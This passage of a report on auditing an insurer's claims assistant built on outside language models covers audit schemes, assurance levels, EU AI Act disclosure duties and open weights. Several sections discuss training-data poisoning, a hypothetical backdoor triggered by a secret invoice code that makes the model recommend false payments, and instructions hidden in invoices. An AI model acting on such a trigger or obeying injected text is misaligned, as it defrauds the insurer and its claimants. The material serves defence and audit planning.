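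SOC 2 and C5 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked in practice (their operating effectiveness) over a period, often six to twelve months.

The auditor judges the design of the second-engineer rule by reading it and considering whether it would stop an unauthorised change if everyone followed it. To judge its operation, the auditor obtains a list of all the changes made during the period and checks a sample for the second engineer's approval. A provider whose engineers routinely ignored the rule could still get a favourable Type 1 report, so the insurer should ask for Type 2.

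### What the report leaves out

The provider chooses which service the auditor examines. A report on the provider's general cloud platform might not cover the language model service that the insurer uses, or a feature added after the audit began.

The report may also exclude subcontractors, which auditors call "carving out". The claims-software company's report may carve out the model provider, whose own report may carve out the cloud company that owns the machines. To trace a claim through all three companies' systems, the insurer would need all three reports, covering overlapping periods. It may struggle to get them, because providers usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and the insurer has no contract with the model provider. The claims-software company may not even have a report, since C5 audits are so extensive and costly that mainly established companies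 can manage them, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*.

Most reports also list controls that the auditor assumes the customer runs. For example, the model provider's auditor might assume that customers keep their access keys secret and cancel the accounts of staff who leave. If a customer doesn't run these controls, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for that customer. In the insurer's case, the claims-software company holds the access key, so the insurer needs evidence that this company runs the controls.

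An auditor can give a favourable opinion even after finding some failures, which C5 calls deviations. The insurer therefore has to read the individual test results as well as the opinion. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the new version of C5 requires the report to explain how the provider dealt with deviations and how subcontractors are involved.

### What the schemes examine in training and configuration

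That new version, C5:2026, came out on 7 April 2026 and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. It has 168 criteria, up from 121. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) lists additions on containers, the separation of customers and software bills of materials (lists of a program's components). The criteria on containers and separation are relevant to the flaws that exposed customers' data at Replicate and Hugging Face. But C5 sets general requirements for any cloud service, and a software bill of materials need not name the models that wrote or filtered the training data. The 2025 draft mentioned AI, but the rule Dethlefs and Nelms describe concerns the provider's own use of AI tools. It bars those tools from replacing experts in judging how serious a vulnerability is.

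For AI services, BSI added a supplement, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), which covers development, testing, validation and operation. One criterion requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management, and another requires it to control access to training data. On its question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI advises customers to request both a C5 and an AIC4 report regularly, for example every year.

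AIC4 fits language models imperfectly. BSI wrote it for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, without an explicit focus on reinforcement learning, which developers often use in post-training. BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria continues. It also considers it an open question how far anyone can audit an AI's robustness, so in AIC4 it asks providers to analyse the problem, take measures and explain the limits of those measures. BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and it leaves any remaining risk with the customer.

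BSI has since drafted a broader framework called A5. According to *A5* (2026), an announcement by the German security consultancy usd, the framework's first criteria form a baseline for AI systems of any kind, and its method follows C5 and ISAE 3000. BSI took comments on the German-language draft until 31 August 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. A provider that offers an A5 report now should say which version of the framework its auditor used.

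The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix on 22 June 2026, with separate guidance for model providers, cloud companies, application providers and customers, among others. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check that a provider's audit policies cover automated model updates, retraining and third-party machine learning libraries. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommend that independent assessments focus on the parts each company is responsible for.

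The customer has many controls of its own to check. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), auditors should confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits. They should also check whether the customer tests its prompts and keeps a record of each version, reviews its suppliers' model updates and can return to an earlier version. The insurer may also need the guidance for application providers, because it built the claims assistant itself.

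Dividing duties by role makes it easier to see who should hold each piece of evidence, but it does not show that the companies' safeguards work together. The claims-software company might rely on the model's refusals to stop malicious requests, while the model provider expects companies that build on the model to add a filter. Each company could still pass its own audit. The insurer can check the combined safeguards only by running test attacks on the complete assistant.

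ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a system, not that any particular model is secure. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), published a draft European version of ISO/IEC 42006 in August.

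| Scheme | State in December 2026 | Training and data | Configuration and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5:2026 | Published; applies to audits from June 2027 | General cloud security only | Separation of customers, containers, suppliers |
| AIC4 | Available since 2021; BSI is not updating it | Data quality, access to training data, AI-specific attacks | Validation, operation and monitoring |
| A5 | Draft; comments closed in August | Baseline criteria for any AI system | The same baseline |
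| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Released in June 2026 | Model updates, retraining, outside libraries | Prompts, access keys, outputs and agents, with duties divided by role |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use | How the organisation manages AI risks | The same management system |

Some other schemes mention poisoning by name. The American certification organisation HITRUST lists data poisoning, model poisoning and compromised third-party models among the topics in its AI security specification. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on high-risk AI, covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. Whichever scheme a provider uses, the insurer needs to know whether the auditor only checked that measures against poisoning existed or also tested how well they worked.

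### Four levels of assurance

Most of these schemes examine controls, but Brundage and colleagues also propose testing the models directly. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What it can still miss | Cost | When feasible |
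|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of API access to several versions, with word probabilities and the option to turn filters off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already done in pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
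| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

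In January, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They said AAL-2 would first require better ways to protect companies' secrets and more standardised methods. The date they gave for AAL-2 has passed, but a provider that advertises an AAL-2 audit should be able to show that the auditor had all the access that level requires. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both depended on significant new investment.

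Even at AAL-1, an auditor has more access than the insurer, which cannot turn off the provider's filters. At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the provider deploys. The insurer cannot confirm this with its own tests, but the check would help only if the audit covered the model behind the claims assistant. Developers run many versions at once, some made for particular customers with different safeguards. An audit of the flagship model may reveal little about the cheaper one the assistant uses.

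Sharing an audit would also save customers money. If 2,000 customers shared one AAL-1 audit at the estimated price of $300,000, each would pay $150 instead of $300,000, and their combined bill would fall from $600 million to $300,000.

### Who pays the auditor

The provider usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the result, but they think this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is critical. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A single client could easily exceed that share of an AI auditor's fees, because there are so few leading developers.

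Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that inspects the auditors' work. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They want progress on new payment models by the end of 2026.

Customers could pay for the shared audit together, although someone would have to organise them. Until then, the insurer can ask who chose the auditor, who set the scope and whether the auditor also sells consulting to the provider. The answers can help the insurer decide how much more evidence to look for, though they will not prove that an auditor was biased.

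### How long the findings last

Suppose the model provider's Type 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, and its auditor issues the next report at the end of August 2027. Just before the new report arrives, the insurer's latest audited evidence is 14 months old. Providers often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed since the last report. The auditor does not check this letter.

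An advantage of auditing controls is that the findings can stay true for longer than findings about a model's behaviour. A finding that two engineers approve every change can remain true through several model releases, while a finding that the model resists a certain attack may be out of date after one. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

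The insurer can apply the same idea by reviewing its providers' reports every year and repeating its own tests whenever the model changes.

### What a controls report says about a backdoor

A controls report can give a customer reason to think some kinds of backdoor are less likely. For example, a few poisoned post-training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a Type 2 report might show that the provider limits who can write or change post-training examples and records who does. This is useful evidence against an attack by an insider or contractor, but it does not show that the model is free of backdoors.

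Auditors check controls by sampling, which finds habits more easily than single acts. Suppose a provider changed its training system 1,000 times in a year, and its auditor examined 25 of those changes at random. If engineers had skipped the second approval on 100 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%

If an auditor sampled 25 of 1,000 changes at random, and one of the 1,000 was malicious and had not been approved, the chance that the sample included it would be 2.5%. If a dishonest colleague had approved the change, the auditor could examine it and find nothing wrong.

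Poison from the public web is harder still, because it can enter through the normal process without anyone breaking a rule. Souly and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00016% of their largest models' training text. If the poisoned documents were of average length, an auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of them:

10,000 × 0.0000016 = 0.016

The auditor would then have to recognise the poisoned data. A report could accurately record that the provider had assessed the risk of poisoning and run its data filters as designed, even if poisoned data had passed through them.

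The higher assurance levels don't fully solve this problem. They give auditors more data and better tools, which should improve the chances of finding a backdoor. But much of the extra effort at AAL-3 and AAL-4 goes into catching a company that conceals things, and a provider that doesn't know about a backdoor isn't concealing it. The insurer should therefore plan for the possibility that every report is accurate and the model still has a backdoor.

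### The insurer's audit file

The insurer's auditor can record each security claim about the assistant with its evidence, and separate the claims the insurer has checked from those it accepts from others. The file below assumes the insurer has obtained the relevant reports.

| Claim | Evidence the insurer holds | Evidence it takes on trust | What remains unknown | Safeguard if the trust is misplaced |
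|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant cannot get another claimant's data | Code, database permissions, attack results, logs | Reports that the other companies keep customers' requests apart | Leaks in shared memory or networks | The assistant can open only the current claim, and the software sends only the details it needs |
| The model is the version the auditor tested | Version names in logs, daily change tests | The intermediary's routing and the provider's version names | Small or occasional substitutions | Renewed tests after an alarm; a fallback service |
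| The model has no hidden behaviour | 3,000 test claims without a failure | The provider's controls over data, staff and training | Whether a rare trigger exists | A person approves every payment after checking the original documents |
| Instructions hidden in an invoice cannot take over the assistant | Attacks on the complete assistant | The intermediary's filter rules | Whether the model would resist without the filter | Narrow permissions; software that rejects unexpected outputs |
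| Nobody keeps or steals claimants' text | Contract terms, the insurer's record of what it sent | Deletion reports and lists of subcontractors | Breaches that the hosts have not noticed | The software removes names and bank details before sending a claim |
| Claims handling can continue without the service | Results of a practice shutdown | The provider's promises about availability and notice | When the service might fail or close | A tested second service, or staff who can process claims by hand |

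In the third row, neither the test claims nor the provider's report would reveal a backdoor that uses a secret invoice code, so most of the protection has to come from the measures in the last column.

### Limiting the harm

Narrow permissions are the most dependable safeguard because they work whatever the model does. The insurer's software, not the model, should select which claim file to open, and the assistant should have no access to the payment system. A model with a backdoor could then still write a false recommendation, but it could not fetch another file or send money.

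The software can also validate outputs. It might accept only a summary, a list of missing documents and one of five permitted next steps, and reject any draft that contains a web link or a policy number from another claim. The insurer's auditor can test these rules fully, because the insurer wrote them. But the rules cannot catch a wrong answer that is in the permitted format. For example, if approval is a permitted step and the backdoor makes the assistant recommend it, the draft will pass.

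The claims handler is there to catch that error, but someone who has seen hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking them. The insurer could have staff assess a random 2% of claims without seeing the assistant's suggestion. If a criminal used the secret code on 20 claims in a year, the chance that at least one would be in this sample is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

This is too low to rely on alone, so the insurer could also require a second person to assess every claim above €1,000 independently. As long as those assessments were sound, a criminal with the code could steal at most €1,000 per claim, or €20,000 from 20 claims. The insurer would still not know whether the model had a backdoor, but it would have a rough limit on the losses a backdoor could cause.

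The insurer's own logs help it investigate afterwards. They should include the full text it sent, the answer, the version name, the handler's decision and the time. The logs contain claimants' details, so the insurer has to restrict access and decide when to delete them.

A fallback service keeps claims moving if the insurer has to turn the assistant off, but it may have the same fault. A second intermediary might use the same model, and even models from different companies may have been trained on the same data. Processing claims by hand is slower but avoids this problem. The insurer should practise the switch, since an untested fallback may not work when needed.

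None of these safeguards can recover text once someone has stolen it from a provider, so the customer can limit the harm from a theft only by sending less beforehand. Removing a claimant's name and bank details helps, but a description of a burst pipe at a particular address may still identify the person.

### Stating the limits in the opinion

An accurate audit opinion can still mislead readers who don't know what the auditor left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report list its exclusions and give the reason for each, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. Readers need the reason because a provider's refusal may be a warning sign about the provider, while a decision to save money is not.

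Research on AI auditing has paid little attention to suppliers. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 publications and derived 43 requirements for auditing whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when conditions change. They then asked 128 practitioners for comments, which led them to add a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains. They have not yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

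For the insurer, the opinion might read as follows:

> The auditor tested the claims assistant from 2 to 20 November 2026, using the model version named in the annex. The insurer's controls over file access, output checks and payment approval were suitably designed and operated effectively from 1 May to 31 October 2026. The auditor did not examine how the provider trained, configured or served the model, because the provider does not give the insurer's auditors access to those stages. The auditor read the provider's Type 2 report for the year to 30 June 2026 but did not test its conclusions. This opinion does not cover whether the model contains hidden behaviour. It lapses if the insurer widens the assistant's permissions, or if the model version changes and the insurer does not repeat the tests in the annex.

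The auditor should put these limits next to the conclusion, since a manager who reads only the first paragraph could think the whole assistant had passed. The insurer's management also has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for a formal record of such decisions when an organisation postpones fixing a problem. The insurer could keep the same kind of record for the unknowns in its audit file, naming the manager who accepted each one and giving the date of the next review.

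## What must providers tell their customers by law?

The insurer sees an audit report only if the provider pays for one and agrees to share it. Legislators can remove that choice, and the European Union has partly done so in the AI Act, its general law on AI, adopted in 2024.

Regulators usually hold a company responsible for its own products because they assume it knows the risks and can control them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that AI supply chains undermine this assumption. A company may not know about a risk built into its AI because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know either, or because the risk appears only when parts from different suppliers work together. A disclosure law mainly helps in the first case, since it can make a provider reveal a known weakness but not a backdoor that nobody has found.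 Microsoft funded the research, although the paper concludes that regulation should reach further up the supply chain, which would also affect Microsoft.

### The objection to the draft Act

Lewicki and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. The draft put most duties on the provider of an AI system, and a customer that built on an AI service could count as that provider. The researchers called such customers "user-providers" and objected that the draft set them "impossible compliance tasks". They argued that these companies would lack the information to meet their duties and the technical influence to correct faults, and that the draft gave them no help in holding suppliers to account. The paper was about bias, but a customer with a security duty would face the same difficulty.

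The adopted Act partly addresses this objection. It has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the claims assistant. These companies must give information to businesses that build on their models, and those businesses can complain to the European Commission if they don't get it. The rules don't give those businesses influence over the model itself.

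### Why the insurer is a "provider" too

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The insurer is a provider because it built the claims assistant and uses it under its own name. The claims-software company is also a provider. The company that made the language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so it has different duties.

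A cloud company that only runs another company's model, under that company's name, does not appear to fit the definition of a model provider. It may still control the numerical precision, routing and memory settings that affect the insurer's security.

### What a model provider must hand over

The main disclosure rule is in the European Commission's *Article 53* (official online text, as amended in July 2026). Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty applies regardless of how risky the finished product is.

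The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. To see how far they would help, the insurer can compare them with the evidence listed in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to study what evidence a company would need to show that its recruitment software complies with the Act when it relies on another company's language model. Their checklist has 94 items and 488 questions. One question is whether an error in a supplier's system could make the product fail, and the suggested evidence includes version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs. The researchers have not yet tested the checklist with users in real recruitment projects.

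The table applies the same approach to the insurer's security audit.

| Evidence the insurer's auditor would want | Does Annex XII require it? | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Provider's website |
| Architecture, number of parameters and release date | Yes | Model card |
| Formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | Technical manuals |
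| Training data | Partly: its type, origin and selection methods, but not the data | Public summary of training content |
| Models that wrote or filtered the training data | Not by name, though the account of the data's origin may mention them | Research papers, if any |
| Results of security tests | Not listed | Model card; the insurer's own tests |
| Who could change the training data or weights | No | Provider's audit report |
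| System prompts and filters | No | Contract terms |
| Advance notice of new versions or routing | No | Contract terms; daily change tests |
| Request logs and records of staff access | No | The insurer's own logs; contract terms |

From the Annex XII information, the auditor can therefore learn what kind of model the insurer is using, but little about how well anyone protects it. The list is only a minimum, so the insurer could argue that it cannot have a good understanding of the model's limitations without the results of security tests. The model provider could reply that those results are trade secrets, which Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects. The article has no rule for settling such a dispute.

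Model providers must also prepare the fuller documentation described in Annex XI, which covers the training process and the reasons for important design choices. They give this to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, not to customers. Punzi and colleagues call Annex XII a "strict subset" of Annex XI and argue that companies building on a model need some of the detail Annex XII leaves out to meet their own duties. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for recording facts about a model, but it largely keeps the same division between what customers and authorities see.

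The insurer buys the model indirectly, through the claims-software company. That company clearly builds the model into its product, so it can ask for the Annex XII documentation. The insurer could argue that it does the same through the intermediary, but the model provider might disagree. A contract requiring the claims-software company to pass on the documentation would avoid this dispute.

### Written agreements for high-risk products

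The Act requires more cooperation when the finished product is "high-risk", such as recruitment software. Annex III also lists assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, but not handling home and car insurance claims. The insurer's assistant is therefore probably not high-risk.

For high-risk products, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the product's provider and each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the product's provider needs to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

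Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers might have to share information about possible vulnerabilities, security safeguards, causes of worse performance, and updates and patches to support the duty to make a high-risk system accurate, robust and secure. A security auditor would learn much more from this than from the information listed in Annex XII. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control, but a company using a model through an API typically cannot see the model supplier's logs. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share relevant logs when a customer suspects a risk.

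The law is less clear about who must sign an agreement when there is an intermediary. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests a separate agreement with every supplier, including the maker of the model. Schnurr thinks this is impractical, because a company may not know all its indirect suppliers, and they may not know that their work ends up in a high-risk product. He proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning that product should have the duty, and that each should obtain what it needs from its own suppliers.

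That reading would make the rule easier to follow, but the insurer would depend on the claims-software company's bargaining power. Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) contains little about duties further up the chain. He also wants suppliers to be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, so that they don't withdraw useful products for fear of unclear duties. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow duties, although he writes in a personal capacity.

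A product can also become high-risk later. If the insurer began using the assistant to set individual prices for health cover, the insurer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(2) would then require the claims-software company, as the provider of the original system, to cooperate with the insurer. A July 2026 amendment specifies that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The company would not have these duties if it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

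Trade secrets limit these duties too. Article 25's confidentiality clause mentions paragraphs 2 and 3, but not the written agreements in paragraph 4. However, Schnurr points to the Act's introductory recital 88, which says suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets when they share information. He suggests letting a regulator or trusted third party check very sensitive facts instead. A contract could arrange for the third party, but Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either option.

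### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from preparing documentation for authorities and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

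The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute explains that the law presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this category if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Their makers must also evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

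The exemption spares the companies that already publish the most from repeating public information in another document. But it doesn't require them to publish their training data or code, so a customer of an exempt open-weight model might receive only the public summary, while a customer of a closed model is entitled to an account of the data's type, origin and selection. The open model's customer can inspect its weights, but those don't show where the data came from.

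For high-risk products, Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from needing a written agreement, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. The maker of such a model could therefore be exempt from the Annex XII duty and still need a written agreement with a company that uses the model in recruitment software.

### Complaints, enforcement and deadlines

Article 89 gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its provider. The European Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints confidentially.

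A complaint is most useful when the breach is visible from outside. The insurer could easily show that it had asked for the Annex XII documentation and received nothing, but it would struggle to show that a document misdescribed the training data, because the evidence would be in the model provider's systems.

Unlike the insurer, the Commission can demand a model provider's documentation and any other information it needs under Article 91. It can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other articles let the Commission test the model, order corrections and restrict sales. The Future of Life Institute notes that if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks facts about the model, the AI Office must provide them. Officials who obtain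 evidence in these ways must protect trade secrets, so the insurer might never see it.

The rules take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models placed on the EU market from this date |
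| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

An insurer whose assistant runs on an older model may therefore have to wait until August 2027 for the Annex XII documentation.

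The AI Office began enforcement informally, and before August 2026 it received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The European Commission says it prefers to use these dialogues first and may use its formal powers where they are not enough. In August, the law firm Wilson Sonsini said it was difficult to predict how the AI Office would use those powers.

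### Audit rights in financial law

The insurer may get more from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is not specific to AI. DORA has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It governs the risks of relying on outside technology, including services that suppliers deliver over a network.

If such a service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must give the financial company (or an auditor it appoints) and the financial supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The insurer has to decide whether the claims assistant supports such a function. It may if claims would pile up without it, but a tested manual process would make this less likely.

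Under DORA, the customer gets information directly, which it does not under the Commission's powers in the AI Act. But DORA does not mention training data, so a supplier could dispute whether an inspection covers it. The insurer would also need contract terms that extend its audit rights through the claims-software company to the model provider. If the assistant is critical and the contract contains no audit rights, the auditor should report their absence as a finding against the insurer, not just as a limit on the audit.

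### Public disclosure in three American states

American state laws on advanced AI require developers to inform mainly the public and state officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements that take effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

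An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The insurer can read a published framework without a contract or a confidentiality agreement, which helps a customer that buys through an intermediary. But these laws focus on severe harm. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A leak of one claimant's bank details falls far below that threshold, and a framework could meet the law without mentioning the filters or version changes that affect the claims assistant.

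## Would open weights, data and code make these products auditable and safer?

Even under disclosure laws, providers keep most of the evidence about their models. Publishing the models, code and settings would be a more direct remedy, because customers and independent experts could then examine them. The argument for this is based heavily on open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

### The argument for openness

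Applied to products like the claims assistant, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A customer cannot secure what it cannot inspect.
2. The customer of a closed AI service cannot inspect the model, the software that runs it or most of its settings.
3. If the provider published these, customers and independent experts could check them.
4. Openness helps people who look for flaws in order to fix them more than it helps attackers.
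5. These benefits outweigh the costs of publishing.
6. Therefore, providers should publish.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argue that a company building on a closed model depends on a provider that can change or remove the model without warning. They say an open model gives the company more control and makes its product easier to audit. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, recommend fully open models over those with only public weights when full auditability is a top priority.

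The American cybersecurity agency CISA and many technology companies support the claim that openness favours defenders. CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024) compares open AI with open-source software. The Stack quotes CISA's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than adversaries. On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta argued in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The list of signatories later grew to 235 companies, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

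The letter's signatories ask the US government not to restrict open-weight models, but they don't ask companies with closed models to release them. Some signatories sell closed models, and others sell chips or hosting to people who run open ones.

A customer can also reduce some security risks without being able to inspect the product. If the claims assistant has no access to the payment system, it cannot send money, whatever its weights contain. Inspection matters most for the risks that remain after access is restricted, such as a claims handler accepting a false recommendation.

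### Degrees of openness

Developers use the word "open" for very different releases. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can publish. Open weights let anyone download, run and change the model. Open data means all or most of the training data from every stage, or pointers precise enough to reconstruct it. An open pipeline includes at least the code for processing data, training, evaluating and serving the model, with documentation. The table gives the paper's examples as of October 2026.

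| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Weights | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA |
| Weights, data and pipeline | The Allen Institute's Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |

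Even some models in the last row have gaps in their public training data. Hugging Face has published all but a small fraction of SmolLM3's training data, and NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of Nemotron 3's.

Developers have often withheld the material a security auditor would most want. Eiras and colleagues classified the parts of 40 influential language models released between 2019 and 2023. Open and closed releases were roughly balanced for weights and the code that runs them, but developers mostly withheld training data and safety evaluations. Meta, for example, published Llama 2's weights without the code or scoring model it used to train Llama 2 on human preferences. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not solve this problem, because it requires public weights but not public training data.

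### The model, the platform and the configuration

The model is only part of the service the insurer uses. The provider also runs a platform, the software that checks accounts, separates customers, filters text and routes requests. The provider chooses a configuration for both the model and the platform. The insurer could therefore separately demand that the provider publish the model, the platform's code, and the configuration with a dated record of every change.

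The table shows what each would add to the insurer's audit if the provider continued to run the service.

| Audit step | Publish the model | Publish the platform's code | Publish the configuration and its changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for poison | Yes, if the release includes the data | No | No |
| Trace the models that wrote or filtered the data | Largely, if the release includes the data and pipeline | No | No |
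| Examine the weights for a backdoor | Yes | No | No |
| Check that the service runs the advertised model | Yes, by comparing its answers with a local copy's, though small changes may escape | No | Partly: gives a version record to compare with test results |
| Learn whether the model or a filter stopped an attack | Partly: the auditor can repeat the attack on a copy without the filter | Shows how the filter works | Shows which rules were active |
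| Read all the instructions the model received | No | Shows where the platform adds text | Yes, if the intermediary publishes its part too |
| Check that other customers cannot read claims | No | Can reveal design flaws | Can reveal unsafe settings |
| Decide when to repeat the tests | No | Partly: shows software updates | Yes |
| See which staff could alter the model | No | No | No |

Switching to an open-weight model would not solve the insurer's problem if another company still ran it. Some of the hosted Llama models that Gao and colleagues tested differed from the weights Meta had published. Customers could read the code of SGLang, the serving software involved in Cloudflare's leak, but could not see the memory settings behind it. A customer may not even know which open model it is using. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the industry has no norm that cloud services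 should tell every downstream user which model is behind a service.

Publishing a configuration also has risks, because an attacker who can read a filter's rules can look for ways around them. But a provider could publish the date and type of each change and show the details only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. If a filter changed on Tuesday, the insurer would know and could repeat its test attacks on Wednesday without reading the new rules. It would still have to trust the provider to record every change.

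### Rebuilding a model from its recipe

A user of open-source software can check that a program came from the published code by compiling that code and comparing the result with the program bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues argue that no practical equivalent exists for leading language models. Few organisations could afford to retrain one, and even an exact repeat of the training would almost certainly give different weights.

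Rounding is one reason. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and processors working in parallel may add them in a different order each time. If a computer kept only three significant digits, the order would change the result:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and a small early difference can affect every later step. If an auditor retrained the model and got weights that didn't match the published ones, they could not tell whether the developer had lied about the data or the computers had rounded differently.

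Developers can avoid this problem by controlling every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose entire training run outsiders can verify. But Zingg and colleagues say that the method has worked only for models with about a billion parameters, is not yet efficient enough for leading models, and requires whoever does the checking to use a lot of computing power.

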